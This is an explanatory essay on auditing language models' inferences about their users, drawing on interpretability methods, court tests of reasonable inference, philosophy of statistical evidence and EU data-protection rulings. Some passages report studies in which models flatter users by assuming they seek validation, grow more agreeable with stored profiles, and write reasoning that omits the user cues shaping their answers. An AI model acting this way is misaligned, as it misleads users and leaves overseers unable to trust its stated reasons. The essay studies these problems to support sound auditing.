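# Auditing Whether a Language Model's Inferences About a Person Are Reasonable

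## What a model infers about its user, and what an audit has to establish

Large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, make inferences about the people who write to them. A model may treat someone as a beginner, a teenager or a likely fraudster even though the person never said so, which can change the answers they get. An auditor has to establish whether the model actually makes such an inference, and then judge it against a standard of what is reasonable.

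A language model can infer several things about a user from one short request. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who asks an assistant to help her write an email to her manager requesting sick leave. She has not described her job, her health or how she gets along with the manager, but a model trained on a lot of text about offices can make a plausible guess at all three. She is presumably an employee who needs permission to stay home, she is probably unwell, and the tone she asks for (apologetic, breezy, stiff) hints at how she and her manager get on. In a fuller version of the example, the user mentions that she woke up with a fever again and can still send a client handoff that night. The researchers' software inferred, with 78% confidence, that she may feel work pressure while sick, and it also listed a possible ongoing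 health problem.

### Facts, memories and inferences

Alice typed that she woke up with a fever, so the fever is a stated fact. If the assistant saves it and brings it up in a later chat, it is using a memory, whether the system kept her exact words or a paraphrase. An inference is a conclusion about her that she did not state, for instance that she has a chronic illness. Monteiro and colleagues describe the process as two hops, one from the message to the explicit facts in it and another from those facts to something further. The second hop needs material from outside the conversation. Alice's email does not contain her rank, so the model has to bring in general knowledge of who writes such emails to whom, and it can bring in stereotypes too.

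Memory and inference can also affect answers differently. MIT's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable* describes a study that collected two weeks of everyday conversations between people and a model, and tested five models on them. A condensed user profile in memory increased the models' agreeableness the most. Mirroring of a user's political views increased only when a model could accurately infer those views from the conversation. Some studies of personalisation deliberately exclude inference. In *Tailored to you* (2026), the researchers gave models conversation summaries or survey-based descriptions of the participants and told the models not to speculate further. They call the effect of inferred attributes an important gap.

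A running product can lose the distinction between what a user said and what the model inferred. Once the system saves the inference "user has a chronic illness" to Alice's profile, the model uses it in the next conversation as though she had said it.

Researchers call these estimates together the user model, a slightly confusing name because the language model holds it. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) defines it as the set of inferences a language model makes about the user during their interaction. The paper also cites an argument from earlier work that showing people their user model is ethically necessary, because it may include protected characteristics they would want to know about or correct.

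### Traits, intent and vulnerability

Traits are the fairly lasting features of a person, such as age, education or income. Intent is what the person is after, and the crudest version of it is whether a request is benign or malicious. Vulnerability is a heightened risk of harm, as with a minor or someone in a crisis. One model can hold estimates of all three. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (Holmov, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a list of 13 attributes that includes gender, income, benign or adversarial intent, and six emotional states, among them stressed, angry and sad. When the researchers changed only one model's internal estimate of the user's intent, from adversarial to benign, the model refused the same harmful requests less often.

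A user's intent includes more than good or bad faith, and usually concerns what sort of answer they want. In *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) asked models for the three most likely descriptions of the person who wrote a message. One message asked whether the writer was wrong to ignore reserved parking signs at supermarkets. OpenAI's GPT-4o gave a weight of 0.5 to annoyance at needless restrictions, 0.3 to a wish for reassurance and 0.2 to resentment of social rules. None of the three described someone who simply wanted an answer. Across the study's personal-advice messages, "seeking validation" was the most frequent two-word phrase in the models' assumptions. Yet participants in the researchers' user study expected objective information more often when asking an AI a question than when asking another person the same question.

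Failing to infer that a user is vulnerable can do as much harm as drawing a wrong inference about their vulnerability. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) sets out a seven-point scale for how likely advice is to harm the particular user who receives it. One example of the top score, virtually certain harm, is telling someone with no income to take on major debt. The same advice might suit someone with a good salary, and an assistant that doesn't notice the missing income will give it to both. People also act on the advice they get. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) analyzed real conversations and found assistants writing complete scripts for value-laden personal decisions, which users then appeared to carry out word for word.

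### Why the inference stays out of sight

If a user mentions the Eiffel Tower and later asks for the exchange rate with the US dollar, a model may give the rate for the euro. This example comes from *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, a paper from the research group Transluce (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025). The model never writes that the user is French. The inference exists only as a tendency to answer as if the user were. When asked for "the capital", the model says Paris, but if the user had mentioned Tokyo's Shibuya Crossing instead, it would have answered for Japan. Choi and colleagues use the term "revealed belief" for what a model takes to be true of the user, as shown by its answers to follow-up requests. "Belief" here is a convenient name for whatever makes those answers consistent with one another, and it need not imply a mind.

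The user in this story sees one answer and has nothing to compare it with. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (Yan, Wu and Le, 2026) describes the same problem in recommendations, which can change after a user mentions Kwanzaa or uses teenage slang. Users can't see what changed the answer, so they can't contest it or opt out.

The reasoning that many current models write out before they answer seems unlikely to reveal the inference reliably. In *User awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues gave versions of Anthropic's Claude the names and email addresses of 280 different users and measured how the model's behaviour changed. The average shifts were small (for well-known AI figures, Claude's stated confidence in its own choices fell by 1.4 percentage points), but some individuals produced much larger ones. The reasoning, which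 the researchers could see only in summary, mentioned the user in 118 of 14,066 trials, or 0.84%. Since the researchers had supplied the user's identity, the reasoning was leaving out the part that identity played. In a comparison of 24 models, Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned the user in 30% of its reasoning traces and the newest GPT and Claude models did so in under 3%, although Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in 63%.

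None of this requires a model to be hiding anything. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues Are Delivered* (2026) measured cases where a model adopted a cue about the user's preferences without recording this in its written reasoning, and states that such gaps do not show deliberate concealment.

### Activations, probes and interventions

Because the text may not show what a model has inferred, researchers also look inside the model. A language model converts each piece of text into a long list of numbers and reworks that list through many layers of calculation before it predicts the next piece. These numbers are called activations. In the models that Holmov and colleagues studied, each list has 4,096 numbers. Nobody can read a user's age off such a list by eye. The Anthropic paper *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations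 of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) calls the raw numbers opaque to a human reader.

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property of the user from a model's activations. To build one for age, a researcher collects many conversations labeled by the user's age group, records the activations, and finds the weighting of them that best separates the groups. That weighting can then be used to guess the user's age group in a new conversation. In an early example, *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) used probes to read age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from an open chat model, Llama-2-Chat-13B. A later check, *How High Is 0.6?* (2026), predicted the same attributes about as well from the wording of the conversations alone, so the accuracy of those probes doesn't establish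 whether the language model had a user model. Some researchers replace the classifier with a decoder, a second language model that describes the activations in words.

A probe can show at most that information is present in the activations, not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, researchers use an intervention, which is a deliberate change to the activations, and check whether the model's answers change as well. When Chen and colleagues set the model's internal estimate of the user to low socioeconomic status, its answer was that no direct flights to Hawaii existed.

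Yan and colleagues instead removed an estimate. They wrote pairs of conversations on the same topics, one with cues to a demographic group and one without, and ended both with a request for five films. They subtracted the neutral conversation's activations from those of the cued one to isolate what the cues added. In some models and for some groups, deleting that component while the model wrote its answer suppressed the shift in recommendations, often better than an instruction to ignore demographics did. Choi and colleagues accordingly accept that a method has found a user model only if the method's reading matches the model's later behaviour and changing what the method reads also changes that behaviour.

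### Four facts that an audit keeps apart

Say the assistant has come to treat Alice as chronically ill. Four different things are now in play.

- Who the user is. Alice either has a chronic illness or does not, whatever any computer makes of her email.
- What the model takes her to be. This is a fact about the model, and one can learn it only from the model's behaviour or its activations.
- What the evidence supports. A fever "again" fits a chronic illness, and it also fits two colds in one winter.
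- What the model does about it. It might add a line to the email about long-term arrangements at work, or it might write exactly the email it would have written anyway.

An inference can be true but unsupported by the evidence, or supported but false. If Alice does have a chronic illness, the model's conclusion is true, but one word in one message was not enough to support it, and the same reasoning would mislabel many people with colds. Now suppose the model concludes only that Alice is ill today. She said she had a fever, people who ask for sick leave usually are ill, and nothing in the message suggests otherwise. If she is in fact well and wants a long weekend, the inference is false, but it would be odd to blame the model for it because the evidence supported it.

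An auditor who checks only accuracy will pass lucky guesses and fail reasonable guesses that turn out to be wrong. Checking only the evidence is also not enough, because a model may hold an estimate for which the conversation offers no evidence. Choi and colleagues found that their models tend to assume a user is in the United States unless something suggests otherwise. Holmov and colleagues averaged their models' internal representations of the user over many conversations. In all three models, the result was a middle-income European man with no political leaning and good intentions, although only the good intentions were represented with high confidence.

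During Anthropic's testing, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a decoder and found signs that the model took the writer for a native Russian speaker. One message mentioned vodka, but the signs appeared before that word, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed the drink to champagne. The cause was faulty training examples that paired prompts translated into English with replies still in the original language. Some of the writers may well have been Russian, but that would not have made the inference any better supported, and a Russian answer was a poor reply to someone who had chosen to write in English.

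### What an audit is, and the order of its steps

An audit is a check against a stated standard, by a method that others can repeat. Someone who reads a few chats and finds the assistant's assumptions creepy may be right, but has not audited anything. For inferences about a user the work goes roughly in this order:

1. Choose the standard. Courts and regulators already have tests for conclusions about a person, and an auditor can borrow from them.
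2. Find the inference, by questioning the model and comparing its answers or by reading its activations.
3. Check that the reading is the model's own inference and that the auditor's question or probe did not produce it.
4. Test whether the evidence in the conversation supports the inference.
5. Compare the inference with the facts, and the model's confidence with how often it is right.
6. Examine what the model does with the inference.
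7. Report the result in enough detail for others to repeat the work and dispute it.

People are most tempted to skip the third step. The conclusions about the sick-leave note came from software that prompts a language model to draw inferences from a user's messages, and Monteiro and colleagues say their study cannot determine whether a deployed assistant would form, keep or use the same ones. Eighteen ChatGPT users who reviewed such inferences from their own chats were likewise judging what a model could conclude about them. An auditor who went straight from those inferences to the fourth step might fault ChatGPT for a conclusion it never drew.

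## What courts ask of an inference about a person

Judges have long had to separate reasonable inferences from guesses, because the difference can decide whether someone loses money or liberty. They developed their tests in accident claims, police stops, pension disputes and reviews of officials' decisions. None of the cases below governs a chat assistant. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, for instance, restricts the police and other parts of government. An auditor can still borrow the tests, but several of them assume that whoever drew the inference can give reasons for it, which a language model may not be able to do.

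### Inference and conjecture

In 1939, the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, decided *Caswell v Powell Duffryn Associated Collieries*, a claim over an accident at a coal mine. Lord Wright, one of the judges, said in a much-quoted passage that "there can be no inference unless there are objective facts" to infer from. An inference from such facts may be practically certain or only reasonably probable. Without any proved facts, a conclusion is speculation, even if the reasoner feels sure of it.

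South Africa's Supreme Court of Appeal, which quotes the passage, adds that an inference need not be the only reasonable one. The High Court of Australia (1952) said that even when there are facts to reason from, choosing between conflicting inferences is conjecture if the facts make them equally probable. A claimant needs facts that make it reasonable to find that the balance of probabilities favors the conclusion, even if it is far from certain.

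The fever in Alice's sick-leave email is a fact that supports the conclusion that she is ill today. Under the Australian standard, concluding that she is chronically ill is presumably conjecture, because two separate colds would explain a repeated fever at least as well. Choi and colleagues found that their models assume by default that a user lives in the United States. That assumption may be right more often than any other guess, but it would not be an inference in Lord Wright's sense because it isn't based on any fact in the conversation.

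This test suits a model well because it does not depend on how the reasoner thought. An auditor can list the facts in the conversation and check whether any of them leads to the conclusion. But every inference also needs background knowledge, in the form of a general premise such as "people with fevers are usually ill." Courts get these premises from witnesses and judges' ordinary experience, whereas a model gets unproven ones from its training text.

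### Suspicion of a particular person

A police officer in the street has to act on much less evidence than a court hears. The leading U.S. Supreme Court case is *Terry v. Ohio* (1968). Martin McFadden, a Cleveland detective, watched two men take turns walking past a store window, about a dozen trips in all, and confer with a third man. He stopped them, patted them down and found guns. The Court held that an officer who stops and searches someone this way must be able to point to "specific and articulable facts", together with rational inferences from them, and that a hunch is not enough. McFadden could not say what had first drawn his attention to the men, but that didn't matter because he could describe what he then saw them do.

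A model has nearly the opposite problem. It gives reasons fluently when asked, but they may not be the ones that produced its inference. In the trials by Zhong and colleagues, Claude's reasoning rarely mentioned the user. The *Terry* test's requirement that facts be articulable is therefore nearly worthless if the model itself supplies the explanation. The requirement that they be specific is still useful, since an auditor can remove a fact from the conversation and check whether the model still makes the same estimate.

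In Europe, the equivalent test is whether the available information would satisfy an outside observer. In 1986, police in Northern Ireland arrested three people under a law that let a constable arrest anyone "whom he suspects of being a terrorist", then released them without charge. British judges had read that law as requiring only an honest suspicion. The European Court of Human Rights held in *Fox, Campbell and Hartley v. The United Kingdom* (1990) that the suspicion also had to be reasonable, which requires facts or information that would satisfy "an objective observer that the person concerned may have committed the offence".

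The British government argued that a genuine suspicion and a reasonable one were in substance the same. It said it could not disclose its intelligence without endangering sources, so it relied instead on Fox and Campbell's 1979 convictions for explosives offences and on the fact that police had questioned all three detainees about specific terrorist acts. The judges replied that convictions some seven years old could reinforce a suspicion but could not be its sole basis, and that the questioning showed only that the officers genuinely suspected the detainees. The government did not have to name its sources, but it did have to provide at least some facts, and it had not. The vote on this point was four to three.

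The difference between honest and reasonable suspicion is perhaps the most useful lesson for an auditor in these cases. Suppose a probe detects an estimate of malicious intent in a model's activations, and an intervention shows that the model refuses a request because of it. This shows that the model really holds the estimate, much as the questioning showed that the officers really suspected Fox. But these findings give an objective observer no reason to think the user is malicious. The ruling on old convictions also has a counterpart in assistants that save notes about their users. A note from a conversation years ago might reinforce a conclusion about someone's health today, but it is weak support by itself.

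However, the observer has to know what information the reasoner had. For an arrest, that is the police file. For a model, it might be the current conversation, the operator's hidden instructions, a saved profile or anything in the training data. An auditor has to decide which of these count before judging an inference, because the choice can change whether the inference is reasonable.

### The owner of the truck

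In *Terry* and *Fox*, the police suspected people of something because of what they had done or were thought to be doing. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Kansas v. Glover* (2020), Deputy Mark Mehrer relied on a database record and an assumption. He ran the license plate of a pickup truck and learned that its owner, Charles Glover, had a revoked driver's license. Mehrer saw no traffic offense and did not try to identify the driver. He assumed that the owner was driving and stopped the truck, and Glover was in fact the driver. The Kansas Supreme Court called Mehrer's suspicion a hunch based on the unstated assumptions that owners usually drive their own vehicles and that an owner who has lost his license will drive anyway.

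The Supreme Court disagreed, eight to one. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for the majority that the inference was a commonsense one that ordinary people make daily, and that it remained reasonable even though owners sometimes lend their cars. Reasonable suspicion requires considerably less than 51% accuracy. Thomas also cited a report that 75% of drivers with suspended or revoked licenses keep driving. But the inference is reasonable only while the officer has no information against it. If Mehrer had known that the owner was in his mid-sixties and had seen a woman in her mid-twenties driving, he would have had no grounds for the stop.

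Justice Elena Kagan agreed with the result but considered each step of the inference separately. She thought common sense supports inferring that a car's owner is driving it, but not that someone who has lost a license still drives, because most people have no idea how often that happens. She was persuaded by the fact that Kansas almost never revokes a license except for serious or repeated driving offenses, so a revocation is evidence that a person is willing to break driving rules. She would have seen the case differently if Kansas had only suspended the license, since states suspend licenses over unpaid parking tickets and child support, and suspensions are mostly related to being poor.

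Kagan also listed ways to rebut the inference. The car might have two registered owners, or be a family minivan rather than a Ferrari. A defendant could cite the "hit rate", or how often such stops find an unlicensed driver, and an officer's own rate might be low enough to invalidate the stop. In Kagan's extreme example, every car has ten drivers and losing a license cuts a person's driving by 90%. The chance that the owner is driving would then be roughly one in a hundred, and the officer would have no reasonable suspicion.

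Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented. The state has to justify a stop, and she thought the majority had reversed that burden by letting police act on an inference whenever they had no information against it. Mehrer had never stated any belief about how often unlicensed people drive. The majority had supplied that reasoning afterwards, in interpreting a seven-paragraph statement of agreed facts. Its statistics also didn't fit the question, since one report combined suspended and revoked drivers and the other covered only fatal crashes. Sotomayor warned that the ruling opened the way to suspicion based on "nothing more than a demographic profile". The majority answered that Mehrer had suspected a particular person of a particular crime.

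An assistant that sees a name on an account and assumes that person is typing draws almost the same inference as Mehrer, and it can be wrong for the same reason, because families share tablets as well as trucks. Kagan's approach transfers with little change. An auditor can split the inference into links, check what supports each one, and look for facts that should have made the model drop it. Hit rates should be easier to collect for a model than for a sheriff's deputy, because an auditor can run the same model on thousands of conversations where the user's identity is known. The low threshold transfers less well, because it was set for a brief roadside stop, after which the officer finds out who is driving. An assistant may never find out who is typing, and the user may never learn that it guessed.

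Sotomayor's complaint about reasoning supplied afterwards applies to auditors too. An auditor might read a conversation and argue that a sensible person could have guessed the user's age from the spelling. That would justify the inference, but the model may have based it on the user's first name.

### Decisions that stand or fall by their reasons

Canadian judges face that problem whenever they review an official's decision. Alexander Vavilov was born in Toronto to a couple later exposed as Russian spies. An official cancelled his citizenship certificate, reasoning that the law excludes children of a foreign government's representatives or employees. The Supreme Court of Canada found the decision unreasonable in *Canada (Minister of Citizenship and Immigration) v. Vavilov* (2019) and used the case to restate how courts should review officials' decisions. According to Law Times' *Rule of law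 requires correctness standard for constitutional questions*, a reasonable decision under the judgment is "justified, transparent and intelligible", and the reviewing judge looks at both the reasoning process and the outcome.

Under *Vavilov*, if an official had to give reasons for a decision, those reasons must justify the outcome. The judge may not replace a bad argument with a better one, even if a better one exists. This is the hardest of the tests to apply to a model. An official's written reasons count because the official is answerable for them and the decision rests on them. A model is not reliably answerable for its explanation of an inference, and the inference does not reliably rest on that explanation.

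The judgment provides for decisions that come without reasons, as when a city council passes a by-law. Judges then look at the record and the surrounding circumstances, and concentrate more on the outcome. An auditor can do the same, but will sometimes pass a sound conclusion that the model reached in a bad way. Experiments can partly address this by showing what caused the conclusion. For example, an auditor might find that changing the user's first name changes the model's estimate of her age, while changing her spelling doesn't. Somebody still has to judge whether a first name is a good enough reason to treat a person as sixty.

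### A true statistic about a group

First names do carry information about age, so the question is what a true statistic can justify. The Los Angeles Department of Water and Power had about 2,000 female and 10,000 male employees. Its records and standard mortality tables showed that women live longer on average, which made their pensions cost more, so the department required women to contribute 14.84% more than men. One woman had contributed $18,171.40, including interest, while a comparable man would have contributed $12,843.53.

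In *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that an employer could not make women pay more than men into its pension plan because women live longer on average. Nobody disputed that average, but Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids discrimination against any individual because of that individual's sex, and many women die younger than the average man. These women took home smaller paychecks and would get nothing back. "Even a true generalization about the class is an insufficient reason", Justice John Paul Stevens wrote, for disqualifying an individual whom it does not fit. Stevens pointed out that actuaries could find differences by race as well (a white baby born in 1973 could expect to live 6.3 years longer than a nonwhite one) and that no one could read the Act as allowing lower pay on that basis. The U.S. Supreme Court (1983)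 later applied the rule to an Arizona plan in which women paid in as much as men but received smaller monthly pensions.

Chief Justice Warren Burger's dissent in *Manhart* is the best short defense of using the statistic. An employer has no excuse for relying on averages to judge whether a particular woman is strong enough for heavy labor, because it can test her, but it cannot find out when she will die. Burger argued that applying reliable statistics treats people as individually as possible when the facts about each person can't be known. Justice Harry Blackmun had similar doubts and thought it unrealistic to require individual analysis for what is basically insurance.

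Burger's argument is weaker for an assistant than for a pension fund, because an assistant can usually ask. If the right answer depends on whether the user is a beginner, asking her will settle that better than any statistic about people who write like her. Asking can fail, since a user may lie about being an adult or be in no state to answer, and duties to notice danger complicate these cases further.

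*Manhart* is also one of the easier cases to turn into an experiment. The judges' simple test was whether the employer would have treated the person differently if her sex had been different. An auditor can send a model a minimal pair, two messages identical except for a cue to the writer's sex, and compare the answers without asking anyone for reasons. The rule is narrow, because it comes from an employment statute that protects listed characteristics. The judges also expressly allowed employers to consider the make-up of a whole workforce when estimating the cost of a pension plan. By analogy, a company could plan its service around the fact that most of its users are adults. *Manhart* doesn't cover whether the assistant may infer that a particular user plays golf, and an assistant's own legal duties are a matter of data protection and consumer law.

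### Five hundred and one gatecrashers

Many lawyers and philosophers think a bare statistic is the wrong kind of evidence against an individual, even when no protected group is involved. The standard example comes from the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen's *The Probable and the Provable* (1977). A thousand people watch a rodeo, and the organizer can prove that only 499 of them paid. There are no ticket stubs or witnesses. The organizer picks one spectator and sues for the price of admission.

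In a civil case the organizer has to show that the claim is more likely true than not. The probability that a randomly chosen spectator didn't pay is 501/1,000, so the organizer should win. The same evidence applies equally to every other spectator. If the organizer sues all 1,000, the court makes them all pay, including the 499 who already have. Most people find this absurd. The California Supreme Court had stated the underlying rule in 1937: "A majority of chances never can suffice alone to establish a proposition" of fact.

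Requiring a higher probability doesn't remove the difficulty. If 900 of the 1,000 spectators did not pay, the probability that a random spectator did not pay is 0.9, yet many people would still hesitate to hold that spectator liable. They would accept the word of a witness who saw the defendant climb the fence, even if that left a probability of only 0.7, so they must value the testimony for something other than a higher probability.

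Judith Jarvis Thomson, in *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (1986), argued that individualized evidence is causally connected to the fact it supports. If a witness's testimony is accurate, the witness says that the defendant climbed the fence because the defendant climbed it. A headcount showing that most of the crowd were gatecrashers has no such link to this defendant. Critics answer that it has a small one, since any gatecrasher in the crowd affected the count, and that Thomson needs to explain which causal links count. On Thomson's view, much of what a user types is individualized evidence. A fourteen-year-old mentions ninth-grade homework because she is in ninth grade, while the share of fourteen-year-olds among a product's users has no comparable connection to her.

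David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher proposed a different test, sensitivity, in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (2012). Evidence is sensitive if it would probably have been different had the conclusion been false. Had the defendant paid, the witness would probably not have reported a climb, but the headcount would have counted against the defendant just as much. (With Cohen's own figures, one more payment makes the count 500 against 500 and the claim fails, but this problem disappears with 900 gatecrashers.) They argue that courts should care because, if judges rely on headcounts, buying a ticket barely lowers anyone's risk of losing a lawsuit, so people have less reason to pay. An auditor can borrow the test by checking whether the model would have drawn the same conclusion about a user who lacked the trait. The argument about incentives transfers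 only in part, because incentives can't change a user's age. It fits inferences about intent better, since an innocent user should be able to avoid suspicion by phrasing a request carefully.

Martin Smith, who set out the idea of normic support in *Between Probability and Certainty* (2016), judges evidence by whether an error would need explaining. If the witness is wrong about the fence, something must explain the mistake, such as bad light, a grudge or a lookalike. If the random spectator turns out to have paid, there is nothing to explain, because 499 people did. Likewise, it would need explaining if the writer who mentions "my ninth-grade homework" were forty, but not if someone who asks about a video game popular with teenagers were. DNA evidence is a difficult case for Smith because courts rely on it all the time, even though a profile can match the wrong person by pure coincidence,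 which needs no special explanation either.

Other philosophers consider the harm of being wrong. In *The Wrongs of Racist Beliefs* (2019), Rima Basu considers a waiter who has read that Black diners tip less on average and concludes that a particular Black diner will tip badly. Basu holds that such a belief can itself wrong the diner, and that a person needs more evidence before believing something when the moral stakes are high. In *The Rational Impermissibility of Accepting (Some) Racial Generalizations* (2020), Renée Jorgensen Bolinger distinguishes assigning a probability to a claim from accepting it, which means treating it as settled and acting on it. In her view, the waiter may know the odds but may not serve the table as though the question were settled, partly because other people will make the same mistake about the same diner elsewhere, and the harm adds up.

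Bolinger's distinction seems to fit language models better than the others do, since a model can hold a graded estimate without treating it as settled. An assistant treats the estimate as settled when it writes an answer that makes sense only for a teenager, and so does a system that saves "user is a teenager" to a profile. The repetition is also worse than with waiters, because one widely used model can make the same mistake about the same kind of person in millions of conversations. Basu's claim that the belief itself wrongs the person is much harder to apply to models, because it depends on what people owe one another in their thoughts, and it is doubtful that a model has thoughts of the relevant kind.

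The obvious objection to all four accounts is that courts will make more mistakes if they reject statistical evidence. In Cohen's version the difference is trivial, since a court that holds everyone liable makes 499 mistakes and one that holds nobody liable makes 501. With 900 gatecrashers, the first court would make 100 mistakes and the second 900. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer made a related point in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003), arguing that all evidence rests on generalizations. Courts trust eyewitnesses, for example, only because people who say they saw something usually did.

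The reply is strongest where a mistake does little harm and the user can see it. If someone asks for a price conversion without naming a currency, the most common one among the product's users is a sensible default, and a user who wanted another will say so. The reply is much weaker when the model refuses a request because people who write in a certain way are more often malicious, since an innocent user gets no answer and no chance to correct the mistake.

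## What data protection and consumer law require of inferences

Most of the courts' tests come from cases where a person drew the conclusion. Data protection law fits a chat assistant more closely, because legislators wrote it for organizations that process information about people by computer. The best-known example is the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. It covers personal data, which is any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Most of its duties fall on the controller, the organization that decides why and how to use the data.

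Lawyers disagree about how far the GDPR protects people against inferences that computers draw about them. Wachter and Mittelstadt, in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019), argue that it protects them poorly. They call inferences "economy class" personal data because people have some control over what a company collects about them but very little over how the company evaluates it. They propose a new right to strengthen this protection. No legislature has adopted it, but it is probably the most detailed attempt to define when a machine's inference about a person is reasonable.

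### The proposed right

The right would apply only to "high-risk" inferences. An inference is high-risk if it invades someone's privacy or damages their reputation, or is likely to. It is also high-risk if someone uses it for an important decision, such as whether to grant a loan, and it is hard to verify because it is a prediction or an opinion. Wachter and Mittelstadt considered requiring both conditions but thought that might set the threshold too high. The conclusion that Alice is chronically ill would meet the first condition, while a guess that she likes short emails would meet neither.

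Before using a high-risk inference at scale, the controller would have to explain three things:

1. Why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference. Any damage to privacy or reputation has to be in proportion to the expected benefit.
2. Why the inference is relevant to the purpose and acceptable for it.
3. Whether the data and the methods are accurate and statistically reliable.

The controller would also have to disclose any reliance on proxies for sensitive attributes, and any counterintuitive link, such as one between how someone clicks and their creditworthiness. Limiting the rule to use "at scale" leaves room for the experiments a company needs to run to show that a method is reliable. German law once had similar rules for credit scoring, starting in 2010. Scorers had to use scientifically sound methods and relevant data, and could not base a prediction solely on a person's address.

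The second half of the right lets people challenge an inference after it is made. If a company wrongly infers that Jessie is a homeowner, Jessie can prove the mistake, and the company has good reason to correct the record. But if it infers that Jade will default on a loan in the next five years, Jade can't yet disprove it. Jade can only argue that the data were irrelevant or incomplete and provide more, and the company may still keep its prediction after hearing the argument.

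That makes the right look rather weak, which Wachter and Mittelstadt accept because they think private companies should stay free to decide how they evaluate people. They want to give people a way to learn how a company has assessed them and perhaps get the assessment changed. The weakness matters less to an auditor, who needs a standard to judge by rather than a legal remedy.

A more serious objection is that the GDPR already requires fairness, accuracy and relevance, so a new right would add little. Wachter and Mittelstadt reply that the accuracy and relevance rules seem to apply only to the data that go into a calculation. Controllers also define their own purposes, often so vaguely that almost any data would be relevant.

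Inferences are harder to justify in advance for language models than for the systems the proposal dealt with. A lender knows it will infer the risk of default, so it can justify that inference beforehand. The operator of a chat assistant can't list everything its model might conclude from a sick-leave email. The operator could still justify the inferences it builds in on purpose, such as an age estimate or a flag for malicious intent, and check the rest by testing a sample of conversations.

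### Whether drawing an inference can invade privacy

*What We Don't Know They Know* (Holder, 2020) retells the story of a man who complained to a Target store in Minnesota because it had sent his teenage daughter coupons for baby clothes. He later apologized, because she was pregnant. She had not told Target, which had worked it out from her purchases using a list of 25 products that together let it guess a due date.

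Some philosophers deny that the inference itself violated her privacy. Target knew what she had bought because she bought it there, and we can suppose that it had also learned the statistics about pregnant shoppers fairly. It then reasoned from things it was entitled to know. People often can't help drawing an obvious conclusion, so it would be odd to say that they violate someone's rights by doing so. On this view, if Target did anything wrong, it was in how it collected the data or in what it did next, such as mailing the coupons to a house where her father might see them.

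Lauritz Munch argues in *Privacy Rights and 'Naked' Statistical Evidence* (2021) that you would have a complaint if someone used an X-ray device to learn a private fact about you, and he sees no good reason why the complaint should disappear if they learned the same fact from statistics. The usual answer is that the X-ray case is different because the snooper had no right to look in the first place. Benedict Rumbold and James Wilson argue in *Privacy Rights and Public Information* (2019) that someone who makes certain facts public may still have a claim to privacy over what others can infer from them.

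The argument about obvious conclusions is weaker for software such as a pregnancy predictor, because a company chooses to build it. The argument applies more strongly to a general language model, which learns such associations in training whether or not anyone wants them. An auditor can mostly leave the dispute open, because both sides agree that a bad use of an inference can wrong someone. They disagree about a model that infers that a user is pregnant and then does nothing with the inference. Munch's comparison suggests that this could already be a privacy violation, while the other side would not object.

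### What the Court of Justice has decided

The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, at first took a narrow view of what counts as personal data. In *YS and Others* (2014), applicants for Dutch residence permits wanted to see the internal memos in which officials had analyzed their cases. The court held that the facts about an applicant in a memo were personal data but the legal analysis was not. It reasoned that access rights exist so that people can check the data about them, and that an applicant can't check a legal analysis in that way.

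*Nowak* (2017) widened the definition of personal data. Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland, had failed an exam and asked for his script. The Court held that his answers and the examiner's comments were both personal data, because the term includes opinions and assessments that relate to a person through their content, purpose or effect. But Nowak could not use the right of correction to fix his wrong answers or dispute the marking. He could use it if, for example, someone had mixed up the scripts.

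Wachter and Mittelstadt concluded from these cases that a person can correct the input to an assessment but generally not its reasoning. The same approach could turn the GDPR's right to contest automated decisions into "an empty shell", because a challenge succeeds only if the decision broke a rule, and data protection law has few rules about what makes a conclusion sound.

The GDPR gives extra protection to data about sexual orientation, health, religion, political opinions and a few other subjects. In *OT v Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (2022), the Court later held that this protection also covers data from which such facts can be deduced. The case concerned a Lithuanian anti-corruption law under which an ethics commission published officials' declarations of interests online, including the names of their partners, which can reveal an official's sexual orientation. In *Meta Platforms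 v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the Court added that the protection applies even if the revealed information is incorrect or the company was not trying to obtain it.

A false inference about Alice's health could therefore count as health data. Read literally, though, these rulings would make almost any long conversation sensitive, because a language model can guess something about politics or health from it. An operator would then need a special justification, such as explicit consent, to process nearly everything its users type. The Court has not had to decide what limits apply.

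In *SCHUFA Holding* (2023), a German lender had turned down a loan applicant after getting a poor score from the credit bureau SCHUFA. The GDPR restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated a probability and that the lender had made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant would be unable to get an explanation, because the lender couldn't explain the score and the bureau wouldn't have to.

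*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) concerned the explanation that people can demand. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. According to the Court of Justice of the EU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the controller must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough. It may be appropriate to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must show it to a regulator or court, which weighs the interests on both sides.

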